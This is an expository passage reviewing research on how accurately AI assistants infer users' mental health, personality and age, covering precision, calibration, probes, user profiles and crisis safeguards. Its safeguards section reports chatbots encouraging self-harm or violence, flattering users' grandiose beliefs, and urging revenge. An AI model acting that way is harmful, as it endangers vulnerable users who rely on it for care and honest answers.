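The ratio is about 1.5 for the ChatGPT classifier and 90 for the imaginary crisis detector. Spittal, Guo and colleagues pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The models in those studies mostly used health records to predict later events, which is probably harder than recognising a crisis someone is describing now. The table applies a ratio of 10 to the one-year base rates that Spittal, Guo and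 colleagues took from earlier research.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

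A study can hide the problem if a high proportion of its sample are cases. In one Turkish study in the review, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the model's precision was 83.5%. In an American study of 864,222 hospital patients, 1.2% had the outcome, and precision was 6.0%. The likelihood ratios were similar (6.2 and 5.4), so nearly all of the difference in precision comes from the proportion of cases in each sample.

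The model trained on conversations with the chatbot Ash has a similar advantage, because 82% of Ash's users were above the threshold. With its false-positive rate of 36%, at most 93% of the people it flagged in that group would be above the threshold. In a population where 10% of people are above the threshold, that figure would be at most 24%.

### Which side of the median

Personality traits have no cut-off for having the condition, so base rates don't apply in the same way. A simple substitute is to ask how often a model puts someone on the correct side of the median, for example in the more extraverted half of the population. If the model's scores and the questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve and have a linear relation (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution), the chance is

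1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%, but the rise is slow at first. For the three chatbots that Peters and colleagues tested, the average correlations of .117, .218 and .443 give about 54%, 57% and 65%. These are lower than the figures given earlier for telling apart two users from opposite halves, because a comparison between two people is easier than a judgement about one. To be right nine times in ten, a model would need a correlation of .95.

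The formula uses the median of the model's own scores. Because GPT-4's scores were too low overall, a company that used the midpoint of the scale instead would do worse.

Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, prefers to divide people into thirds because so many are close to the median. With a correlation of .25, 44% of people in the top third on one measure are also in the top third on the other, compared with 33% by chance. For the middle third, the figure is 34%, so a medium score on one measure barely helps predict the other. By this method, "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" is true for more than half of people only when the correlation exceeds .40. The assessment bot's average correlation is just above that threshold, and the plain assistant's is far below it.

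But it isn't fair to expect perfection, since Mõttus also calculates that about a quarter of people would land in a different third if they retook the same good questionnaire two weeks later.

A model's judgement about one person is more likely to be right when the score is extreme, but few people get extreme scores. At a correlation of .443, someone the model places two standard deviations above average has an 84% chance of actually being above the median. At .117, the chance is only 59%.

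### Calibration

Some models give a probability instead of a flag. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% chance of depression are depressed. Researchers usually check this by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual rate of depression. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports an average gap of 4 percentage points.

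A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell people apart. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that predicting the average for every case looks well calibrated but provides no information about individual cases. For example, giving every user in the ChatGPT study a 25% chance of being above the threshold would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help identify which users were above it.

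Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Suppose a model learned from a study in which half the participants were depressed, and it gives a new person an 80% chance of being depressed. If only 10% of people in that person's population are depressed, the same evidence supports a probability of about 31%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several ways to correct a trained model's probabilities, including histogram binning, in which developers group similar predictions and replace them with the rate they observed in that group. To do this, developers need questionnaire scores or diagnoses from the population where they will use the model, and they may not have them.

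Asking a language model how sure it is may not help identify its more accurate judgements. *DepressLLM* (2025) tested models on personal narratives and found that keeping only the judgements with high self-reported confidence made performance worse. A confidence score calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible PHQ-9 scores worked much better. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least .5 gave an accuracy of 80.0% but left almost a third of the people without a judgement.

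### Choosing a threshold

Any detector can find more true cases if its operator accepts more false positives. Mõttus illustrates this trade-off with a correlation of .25, using a conscientiousness test to find the top quarter of job performers.

| People selected by the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 31.4% | 62.8% |
| Top 25% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Top 10% | 40.4% | 16.2% |
| Top 5% | 43.5% | 8.7% |

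The correlation is too weak for any cut-off to identify individuals reliably. Even the strictest one flags more people wrongly than correctly, and it misses more than nine in ten of the people it is supposed to find.

Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that a user has the condition, leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false flag. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when

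p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Suppose missing someone in crisis is 99 times as bad as showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it. Showing the number is then justified if the chance that the user is in crisis is above 1%. The hypothetical crisis detector's flags are correct 12% of the time, so they meet that threshold. If the response is to send police to the user's home, a false flag might be half as bad as a miss. The threshold then rises to 33%, and 12% is well below what would justify sending them.

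Real thresholds can be very low. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model for people in New South Wales who receive medication for opioid dependence. With a threshold of 0.15%, the model would pick out an average of 5,160 of 28,000 patients each month for targeted screening or prevention. If its probabilities are calibrated, that threshold makes sense only if missing a case is at least about 670 times as bad as an unnecessary check. That could well be true if the check is a brief conversation with a nurse.

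When help is easy to provide and the detector is inaccurate, it can be better not to use the detector at all. Spittal and colleagues conclude that current models are too inaccurate to be used to decide who gets treatment after self-harm, and recommend assessing every patient's needs instead.

### Evidence that builds up over months

An assistant can judge the same user repeatedly, but the judgements add less evidence when they share the same errors. Suppose the ChatGPT classifier flags someone in six consecutive months. Each flag multiplies the odds of depression by about 1.5, so six independent flags would raise the probability from 10% to 57%. But a user who is writing a novel about an unhappy family could trigger the classifier every month for the same reason. If the errors are entirely shared, six flags provide no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 14%.

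Most cases fall somewhere in between. As Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, sources with related errors are worth only a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. If k sources have errors of equal size and any two sets of errors correlate at ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

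independent sources. However large k becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

Asking several models has the same limit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of .77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and thirty such models would be equivalent to about 1.3. More accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes tend to be more similar. Neither paper tested psychological inferences, but the two models in the Italian Facebook study seem to have had the same problem.

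In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, the model's accuracy in inferring a user's country rose from 59% with the first 5% of their messages to 81% with all of them, presumably because local details kept appearing. Accuracy for gender rose only from 73% to 76%. The model was right about 46% of the women after a quarter of their messages and 50% after all of them, which is no better than chance. If a model takes technical questions as a sign that the user is a man, more technical questions will only strengthen that inference. More text even made some results worse. Accuracy for Brazilian users fell from 94% with a quarter of their messages to 81% with all of them.

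A language model can probably judge a person more accurately from a moderate amount of text than from almost none. *VIKI* (2025) tested a language model's personality scores on 250 social media users and found the smallest errors after excluding people with a single post and people whose scores varied widely between runs.

A long history also lets a model compare users with their own past. If someone's dialect or job inflates their score by the same amount every month, subtracting their usual score removes that error. Sehgal and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT should point users to help only when they disclose much more than is usual for them. This method can miss someone who has been depressed for the whole history, because they have no healthy period to compare with. A sudden change may also only mean that the person has started a new job or a new novel.

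### Weak signals across millions of people

A signal that is nearly useless for judging one person can still be valuable to anyone who deals with millions. Mõttus gives the example of conscientiousness and health, which correlate at about .05. Knowing which third someone is in for conscientiousness raises the chance of correctly guessing their third for health from 33.3% to only 34.7%. But if the link is causal, a cheap programme that reached a million people with low conscientiousness and raised 10% of them to a medium level could move nearly 2,000 people out of poor health.

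Weak detectors can also measure changes in a group. With the ChatGPT classifier's error rates, a rise in depression from 10% to 12% of users would increase the share it flags from 33.9% to 34.2%. In a sample of 766 people, that difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. With a million users in each period, it would be about five times the standard error, so a company could detect the rise without knowing which users had become depressed. The company would have to be sure that the false-positive rate had stayed the same, however, because a small change in what people write about could raise the flagged share by the same amount.

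Advertisers can benefit in another way, because showing someone the wrong advertisement costs them little. Suppose a company has one advertisement for the more extraverted half of its users and another for the rest, and infers extraversion with a correlation of .117. Among 10 million users, about 370,000 more people would see the advertisement meant for them than if the company had chosen at random. If matched advertisements sell even slightly better, targeting could be worthwhile, although the company would still misclassify 46% of its users.

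## How an assistant forms and keeps a picture of its user

A language model's answers depend partly on its assumptions about who is asking, so its inferences can affect a user even if nobody runs a depression detector on their chat history. The model begins to form these assumptions within a single conversation. Many assistants also save notes between conversations, and some experimental systems write an explicit profile with a confidence score for each statement. All three are user models, but a user can read a saved note much more easily than an assumption inside the language model.

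### Assumptions inside the model

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes activations as input. If a probe can distinguish users who are children from users who are adults, the activations contain information about age.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, such as being an older adult or a man. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the model's activations at the last word of that sentence.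 On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age group, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* warns that this risk is greater with more complex probes, which is one reason to prefer simple ones.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations changed the chatbot's answers. They shifted the activations towards values such as "male" or "female" and asked 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to tell which answer in each pair came from which setting. It succeeded for 93% of the questions about gender, 97% for socioeconomic status, and all of them for age and education. The changes could affect facts as well as tone. The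 chatbot initially suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

The probes were less impressive with real people. Nineteen volunteers asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and in some of the tasks a dashboard showed them the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 volunteers had degrees and 11 were women, so labelling everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. Over all turns, the readings were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

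A probe measures what the model assumes about a user, so some of these errors were correct readings of a false assumption. The dashboard showed one man as a woman, for example, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

The 98% is also hard to interpret because the conversations are artificial. A model told to write a conversation with a female user will tend to choose stereotypically female subjects, and a probe could score well by detecting those. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate what users state about themselves from the stereotypes in what they discuss. In some, the user first stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a particular group.

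Neplenbroek and colleagues found that when users had said nothing about themselves, asking about a topic stereotypically associated with a group shifted how all three tested models internally represented the user, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when users had stated their identity, so a model could represent a man who asked about clothing design as a woman, even after he had said he was a man. The researchers could counter the effect by using a probe to push the model's activations back towards the stated identity.

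There is less evidence about psychological attributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes that identify the emotion in a text. Most of the relevant information forms in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, the probes' accuracy hardly improved after the tenth layer. But recognising the emotion in a text is closer to reading comprehension than to inferring something the writer has left out.

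Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, came closer to studying how models infer psychological states. They trained decoders, models that turn another model's activations into statements of its assumptions about the user. One such assumption is that the user is paranoid, which could lead an assistant to reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders identified assumptions better than direct questions to the model did, and they predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its activations.

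A developer could use a decoder like this to detect that an assistant is treating someone as paranoid, but not to determine whether the person is. To check that, researchers would have to compare the model's internal representations with users' questionnaire scores or diagnoses, as they do with other methods of inference.

### What an assistant remembers and what it infers

An assistant that saves information between conversations can save either what the user said or what it concluded. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) calls the first memory and the second inference. It treats them as two steps, in which the assistant extracts facts from the user's messages and then draws conclusions from those facts.

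This distinction is much the same as that between disclosures and latent inferences. Anyone can check a memory, such as "the user's flatmate is away", against the original message. An inference also depends on general knowledge about the kind of person who writes such things, which is how stereotypes influence it.

Monteiro and colleagues describe ChatGPT's Saved Memory feature as storing paraphrased summaries of past conversations. They report that several platforms let users read and delete what the assistant has stored about them. This makes saved memory much easier to inspect than activations.

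Paraphrasing can blur the distinction between what a user said and what the assistant inferred. "The user was worried about a cover letter" is close to what the user said, while "the user lacks confidence about job applications" turns one remark into a lasting trait. Both would look like ordinary entries in a list of memories. If the user deleted the second entry, the model might still draw the same conclusion from a later message.

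### From one message to a profile

The clearest published design for explicit profiling is the General User Model, or GUM, which Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built to learn about people from everything they do on a computer. Monteiro and colleagues adapted it to ChatGPT histories. One of their examples is a woman who asks for help with a note telling her manager that she is sick. Her message could pass through the system like this:

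1. The system records observations, such as that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff tonight. She said both of these things.
2. A language model infers that she may feel pressure to work while sick, which she did not say.
3. The model gives this inference a confidence score of 78%. In the original GUM, it also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date.
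4. The system searches for related statements already in her profile, and the model rewrites them, with new confidence scores, to take account of the new one.
5. Weeks later, she asks for help planning a busy month. The system retrieves the statement about work pressure, and the assistant suggests a lighter schedule without her having mentioned her health.

The last step is hypothetical. Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. It interrupts the user when a suggestion's expected benefit outweighs its expected downsides, a rule much like the one for choosing a detector's threshold. But the language model estimates the benefit, the downsides and the probability, so a mistaken profile can distort all three.

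To test GUM's accuracy, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people give it their last 200 emails and then judge a sample of its statements about them. The participants judged 76% of the statements correct, including all those with the highest confidence score. Similarly, 18 people rated 77% of 215 inferences from ChatGPT histories as accurate.

These figures look much better than the weak correlations for personality, but the test is easier. People read a statement and then agreed or disagreed with it, and some statements would fit almost anyone, such as that the person "values their privacy and is interested in how their personal information is used". Many others were about work or hobbies, which are easier to infer than mood. GUM did make some psychological inferences in a five-day trial in which it watched five people's screens, such as that one was unhappy with their job and that another might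 be stressed by unread emails. Both agreed. However, a system that can see someone's private messages may be reading what they told somebody else rather than inferring it.

GUM's confidence scores are also less informative than they look. Shaikh and colleagues evaluated them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. GUM scored .17 on the emails, only slightly better than the .18 it would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. In the screen trial, participants judged 79% of the statements to be correct, and GUM scored .28, worse than the .17 it would have got by giving every statement 79%. The researchers report that most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, but a stated confidence of 78% still can't be taken as a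 78% chance that the statement is true.

Some errors come from text that the user didn't write. GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of one person's interests and gave the resulting statement fairly high confidence. In the ChatGPT study, the system treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the user.

### When a passing mood becomes a trait

Revising a profile should make it more accurate, but it can also misrepresent a few incidents as a habit. Shaikh and colleagues give an example in which GUM first records that a user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that the user is sending ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

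The same process could do more harm when applied to moods. If the cover-letter writer sent another worried message a week later, a system might conclude from the two messages that "the user is an anxious person" and become more confident, even if both were about the same application. One participant in the ChatGPT study found that the system had treated a single request as an ongoing pattern of behaviour.

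GUM's main protection against this is its decay score, which should make temporary conditions fade while lasting facts remain. When the system searches a profile, it multiplies each statement's relevance by

e^(−2 × decay score × age in days)

With this formula, statements with higher decay scores fade faster. Yet in the paper's examples, being a PhD student has a score of 1.0 and fixing a bug in a program has a score of 0.6. After one day, the first would keep only 14% of its relevance and the second 30%, the opposite of what the researchers intended. The examples may use a reversed scale, but in a real system this mistake could cause last week's low mood to stay relevant longer than a permanent fact.

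Even a correct formula would depend on the model's guess about how long a condition lasts, and a single message rarely shows how long that is. A more cautious system could keep the date and the original wording ("worried about a cover letter on 3 March") and wait for evidence from other situations before describing the person.

### Whether the scores are repeatable

A system that tracks a user's state also needs to give the same score when nothing has changed. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested this with 15 Polish call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments. Three models received the audio and transcripts, and each scored every segment four times on 213 measures, including emotion, engagement and style of thinking.

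The researchers counted a measure as highly repeatable if at least 90% of the variation in its scores came from differences between segments rather than between runs. GPT-4o audio reached this standard on 88 measures, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 126. Only 31 reached it in all three models, and the models gave nearly identical values for only nine of those.

Of about 60 measures, one Gemini model reached the standard on only three and the other on only four, and emotion was among their least repeatable categories. Simple counts and lengths were much more stable than measures that required interpretation. An assistant that changes its tone whenever a user's emotion score changes could therefore be reacting to random variation between runs.

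Averaging the four runs raised the number of measures that were highly repeatable in all three models from 31 to 89, but the models gave nearly identical values for only 19 of the 89. Averaging also makes more sense for analysing old conversations than for deciding how to answer the current message, when an assistant may have time for only one run.

Newer models aren't always more consistent. Most categories of measures became more repeatable between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, but average repeatability for users' communication preferences and personal style fell from .98 to .85. An assistant that kept a profile through such an update might record a change in the user when only the model had changed.

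Repeatable scores can still be wrong, as the personality scores for the Italian Facebook posts often were. Krzemińska and colleagues tested whether each model's scores were consistent and whether different models gave similar scores, but such agreement doesn't show how the callers felt.

A detailed profile can create the same false reassurance. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, assume that short, task-focused chats can't reliably reveal personality. They had models play the user from such a chat, fill in a personality questionnaire as that user, and respond to various situations. For one model, the correlation between its questionnaire answers and its responses was .74 with only the original conversation and as high as .88 with a written profile.

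GPT-5.5 wrote the profile from the same conversation, so the profile contained no new evidence about the user. It made the portrayal more coherent but not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers say their measure doesn't show how well a portrayal matches the real person.

### Whether assistants respond to a user's state

Even an accurate, up-to-date profile is useful only if the assistant responds to it sensibly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are "state-blind", meaning they give a panicking user and a confident user much the same answer.

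Some researchers argue that people's writing reflects their psychological states more than their traits. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each post from a different forum, and had GPT-4o estimate the writer's personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. By their calculation, 74% of the variation in the scores was between posts by the same person and 26% was between people.

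The 74% includes measurement error, apparently a great deal of it. The researchers scored every post in two ways, and the two scores for the same characteristic correlated at an average of only .06. They also acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the 26%. If they calculated it from the variance of each person's three-post average without correcting for this, random scores would give 25%. Their results for individual scales ranged from 25% to 31%. People's moods and behaviour clearly vary with the situation, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

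Harry and colleagues tested state-blindness separately from this calculation. They gave GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B 127 questions, each with either no information about the user or one of six descriptions, such as a distressed person seeking reassurance or a driven, assertive one. Adding any description changed the answers, but the differences between descriptions were not statistically reliable (p = .054).

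That result is too close to the usual threshold of .05 to show that the models ignored the descriptions. More than half of the questions also came from a survey of public opinion, where there may be little reason to change an answer for an anxious user. The general measure of similarity in meaning used to compare answers could miss a kinder tone or a sentence of reassurance. Because the prompts stated the user's psychological profile outright, the experiment can't show whether models notice a change of mood during a conversation. All three models are also much less capable than those people use now.

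Harry and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the problem. Developers often train assistants with reward models, which score answers, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score higher. The researchers gave three reward models identical answers and changed only the description of the user. Compared with giving no description, describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.08 and 1.12.

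The two reward models that lowered their scores for distressed users lowered them almost as much for driven, assertive users, so the presence of a description seems to have affected the scores more than distress did. Still, if a developer adds information about users' moods to the training data, the choice of reward model could determine whether the assistant learns to give distressed users better or worse answers.

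## Using inferences to protect users

An assistant that misreads a user's state of mind can make it worse, for example by agreeing with a delusion or missing a suicidal crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Some had come to believe they had made great scientific discoveries, and others that the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

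The logs held 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a Gemini model label them. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings 66% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time. In about 10% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases. (One passage gives 17%, which looks like a mix-up with the share of cases in which it discouraged violence.)

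These failures are a good argument for better safeguards but a weaker one for more inference, because the users had stated their thoughts outright. One user threatened to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

Delusions take more judgement to recognise, because people describe them openly but as discoveries rather than symptoms, and a novelist might type the same words. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. But an assistant can avoid endorsing a false belief without deciding whether the user has psychosis. In an example from OpenAI, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, and suggests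 talking to someone.

Training an assistant not to flatter anyone would protect vulnerable users without the company having to judge which users are vulnerable. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

### What current safeguards respond to

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that scans conversations with Claude for talk of suicide or self-harm. When it finds some, a banner offers helplines and a chat with a trained professional. The classifier also responds to fiction about suicide, so it doesn't have to determine whether a story is really about its writer. This is sensible when the only harm from a mistake is an unnecessary banner.

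OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, and to respond differently when it detects them. It defines emotional reliance as an attachment to the chatbot that interferes with the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT encourages them to keep up their human relationships.

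More serious interventions involve other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets users name an adult whom the company may alert. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves. Trained staff then review the case. They send an alert only if they agree that the risk is serious, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*.

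All of these safeguards respond mainly to what people say in a conversation, and none requires a diagnosis or an estimated PHQ-9 score. Partnership on AI (2026) points out that companies differ in how they detect risk and what they do next, and often don't explain either. That makes it hard for outsiders to compare them.

### How common these conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show three kinds of warning sign. It does not appear to have updated them since.

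| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% (explicit only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these shares at roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, based on about 800 million weekly users at the time. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

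Of the two figures for suicide, only the share of messages includes implicit signs. If the 0.15% of users sent a typical number of messages, a third of their messages would have to contain such signs to make up 0.05% of all messages on their own. More likely, these users write far more than average, or many of the messages come from people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts and so aren't counted in the 0.15%. OpenAI has not said how many people only hint.

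OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. Suppose 0.05% of users had explicit conversations about suicide. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users would give an estimate of about 0.15%, three times the true figure. A detector that missed many cases would give too low an estimate.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. It gives no figure for how often clinicians agreed that a user was suicidal, psychotic or emotionally reliant. The estimates show that even rare problems affect very many people, but not how accurately OpenAI can identify those people.

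### Responding to disclosures and screening silently

An assistant could respond only when users say something is wrong, or a company could silently score every user for signs of depression or suicide risk. The first approach is much more accurate for the people it covers.

In the study of delusional chat logs, the Gemini model flagged 81 user messages as suicidal, and two researchers who read them all agreed with 69. The other 12 were the only false alarms in a collection of 391,562 messages, including the chatbots' replies. By contrast, Sehgal and colleagues' classifier for ChatGPT histories wrongly flagged about a third of the people who scored below the PHQ-8 threshold. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because one model classified messages and the other classified people.

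Even explicit language can mislead a model. Gemini flagged 133 messages as violent, but the researchers agreed with only 82 of those flags. They had already revised their instructions many times to help it tell role-play from sincere statements. They warn that people use many euphemisms for suicide, but their check of unflagged messages was too small to show how many suicidal ones Gemini missed.

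Silent screening could in principle reach people who never mention their distress, but when a crisis is rare, even a very good detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

The cover-letter message should not trigger any of the safeguards described here. The writer is tired and discouraged but does not mention self-harm. If they added that everyone would be better off without them, the assistant should respond to that sentence, and a depression score calculated from their earlier messages would add little.

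### Hints, and changes over weeks

Safeguards that judge one message at a time can miss a crisis that develops slowly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns.

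OpenAI's main response to this problem is to carry some information from one conversation to the next. A user might hint at suicidal thoughts on Monday, then on Thursday ask a question that seems harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about such hints. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

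OpenAI reports that these changes improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate or say whether 39% is a relative gain, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone's harmless questions as warning signs, and the user might never know why.

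Safety summaries require more inference than a banner does, because the assistant has to interpret a user's question in light of something they hinted at days earlier. But the summaries rely on what the user wrote about a possible danger, and OpenAI limits them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they are much narrower than a general profile of someone's mental health.

An assistant that remembers a user's crisis doesn't necessarily support them well afterwards. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remembering Is Not Enough* with 14,256 simulations based on the chatbot histories of 22 people. One language model played the user and another played an assistant with a memory. After 30 ordinary conversations, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety, and then the two had about 30 more conversations. The user brought up the crisis again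 in some simulations but not others.

The researchers worked with clinicians to define when a user would be ready for each kind of advice. A plan for months of therapy would be premature for someone who is still overwhelmed and needs help getting through the next hour. In conversations about the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar stretches of ordinary conversation. Premature advice was most common (18.4%) when users returned to the crisis in distress and then withdrew from the conversation.

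The assistant failed more often by leaving out support. It said something clearly unhelpful in only about 2% of sessions, so a test that looked only for harmful replies would have missed most of its failures. When users didn't return to the crisis, 59% of sessions in the suicidal-thoughts simulations and 83% in the anxiety simulations lacked support that clinicians expected. When users did return to it, these figures fell to 31% and 67%. The most frequent omissions were failing to follow up and failing to help plan what to do next. The assistant often left the user to raise the crisis, even though it had the crisis in its memory.

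Min and colleagues also simulated users who said they were fine but showed signs of lingering distress. The assistant's advice to them was well timed in 89% of cases, better than for any other group. However, this measure covers only the timing of the advice it gave, not whether it noticed the hidden distress. These users had also begun by mentioning the earlier crisis, which gave the assistant a strong clue.

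All of these users were simulated, and the assistant was an openly available model with a memory system that the researchers built. The study is better evidence of how an assistant can fail than of how often commercial assistants fail, and it can't show whether better timing would have helped anyone.

The evidence is weaker still for people who never mention a crisis. Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that assesses technology for children, found that leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. ChatGPT was also hardly more likely to recommend professional help to users with higher depression scores than to others. Inference could therefore help, but no public test shows that a deployed assistant can reliably identify people who hide their distress.

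### Age prediction as a test of silent inference

ChatGPT already estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that bases this estimate on the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also consider the general topics a user discusses. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved people it believes to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, a version that limits some sensitive content.

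Common Sense Media tested the age system by sending about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that the testers wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in a reply, but the age system still classified the accounts as adult.

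A week may be too short for a fair test of a system that relies on patterns over time. The language model that Zaman and Garimella tested also needed most of a user's messages to infer their age. But a 13-year-old could be harmed in that week, and the system should need less time than that to detect a plain statement of age.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has also mistakenly placed some adults in the teen version, and that some of them objected to giving up private information to get out. They can confirm their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company called Persona. OpenAI prefers this kind of error, since it applies the teen protections whenever it is unsure of a user's age. Neither report shows how often the system is wrong.

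Mental health would be harder to infer than age, which has a correct answer that a user can prove. No document shows that someone isn't depressed, so a person whom a hidden system wrongly classified as depressed would have no comparable way to correct the error, even if they found out about it.

### False alarms and missed cases

Some false alarms do more harm than an unneeded helpline banner. If ChatGPT treats an adult as a teenager, the adult loses access to some content. A mistaken message to a friend or parent could damage a relationship or reveal something the user wanted to keep private, so it makes sense for OpenAI to show helplines automatically but have people review a case before alerting a trusted contact.

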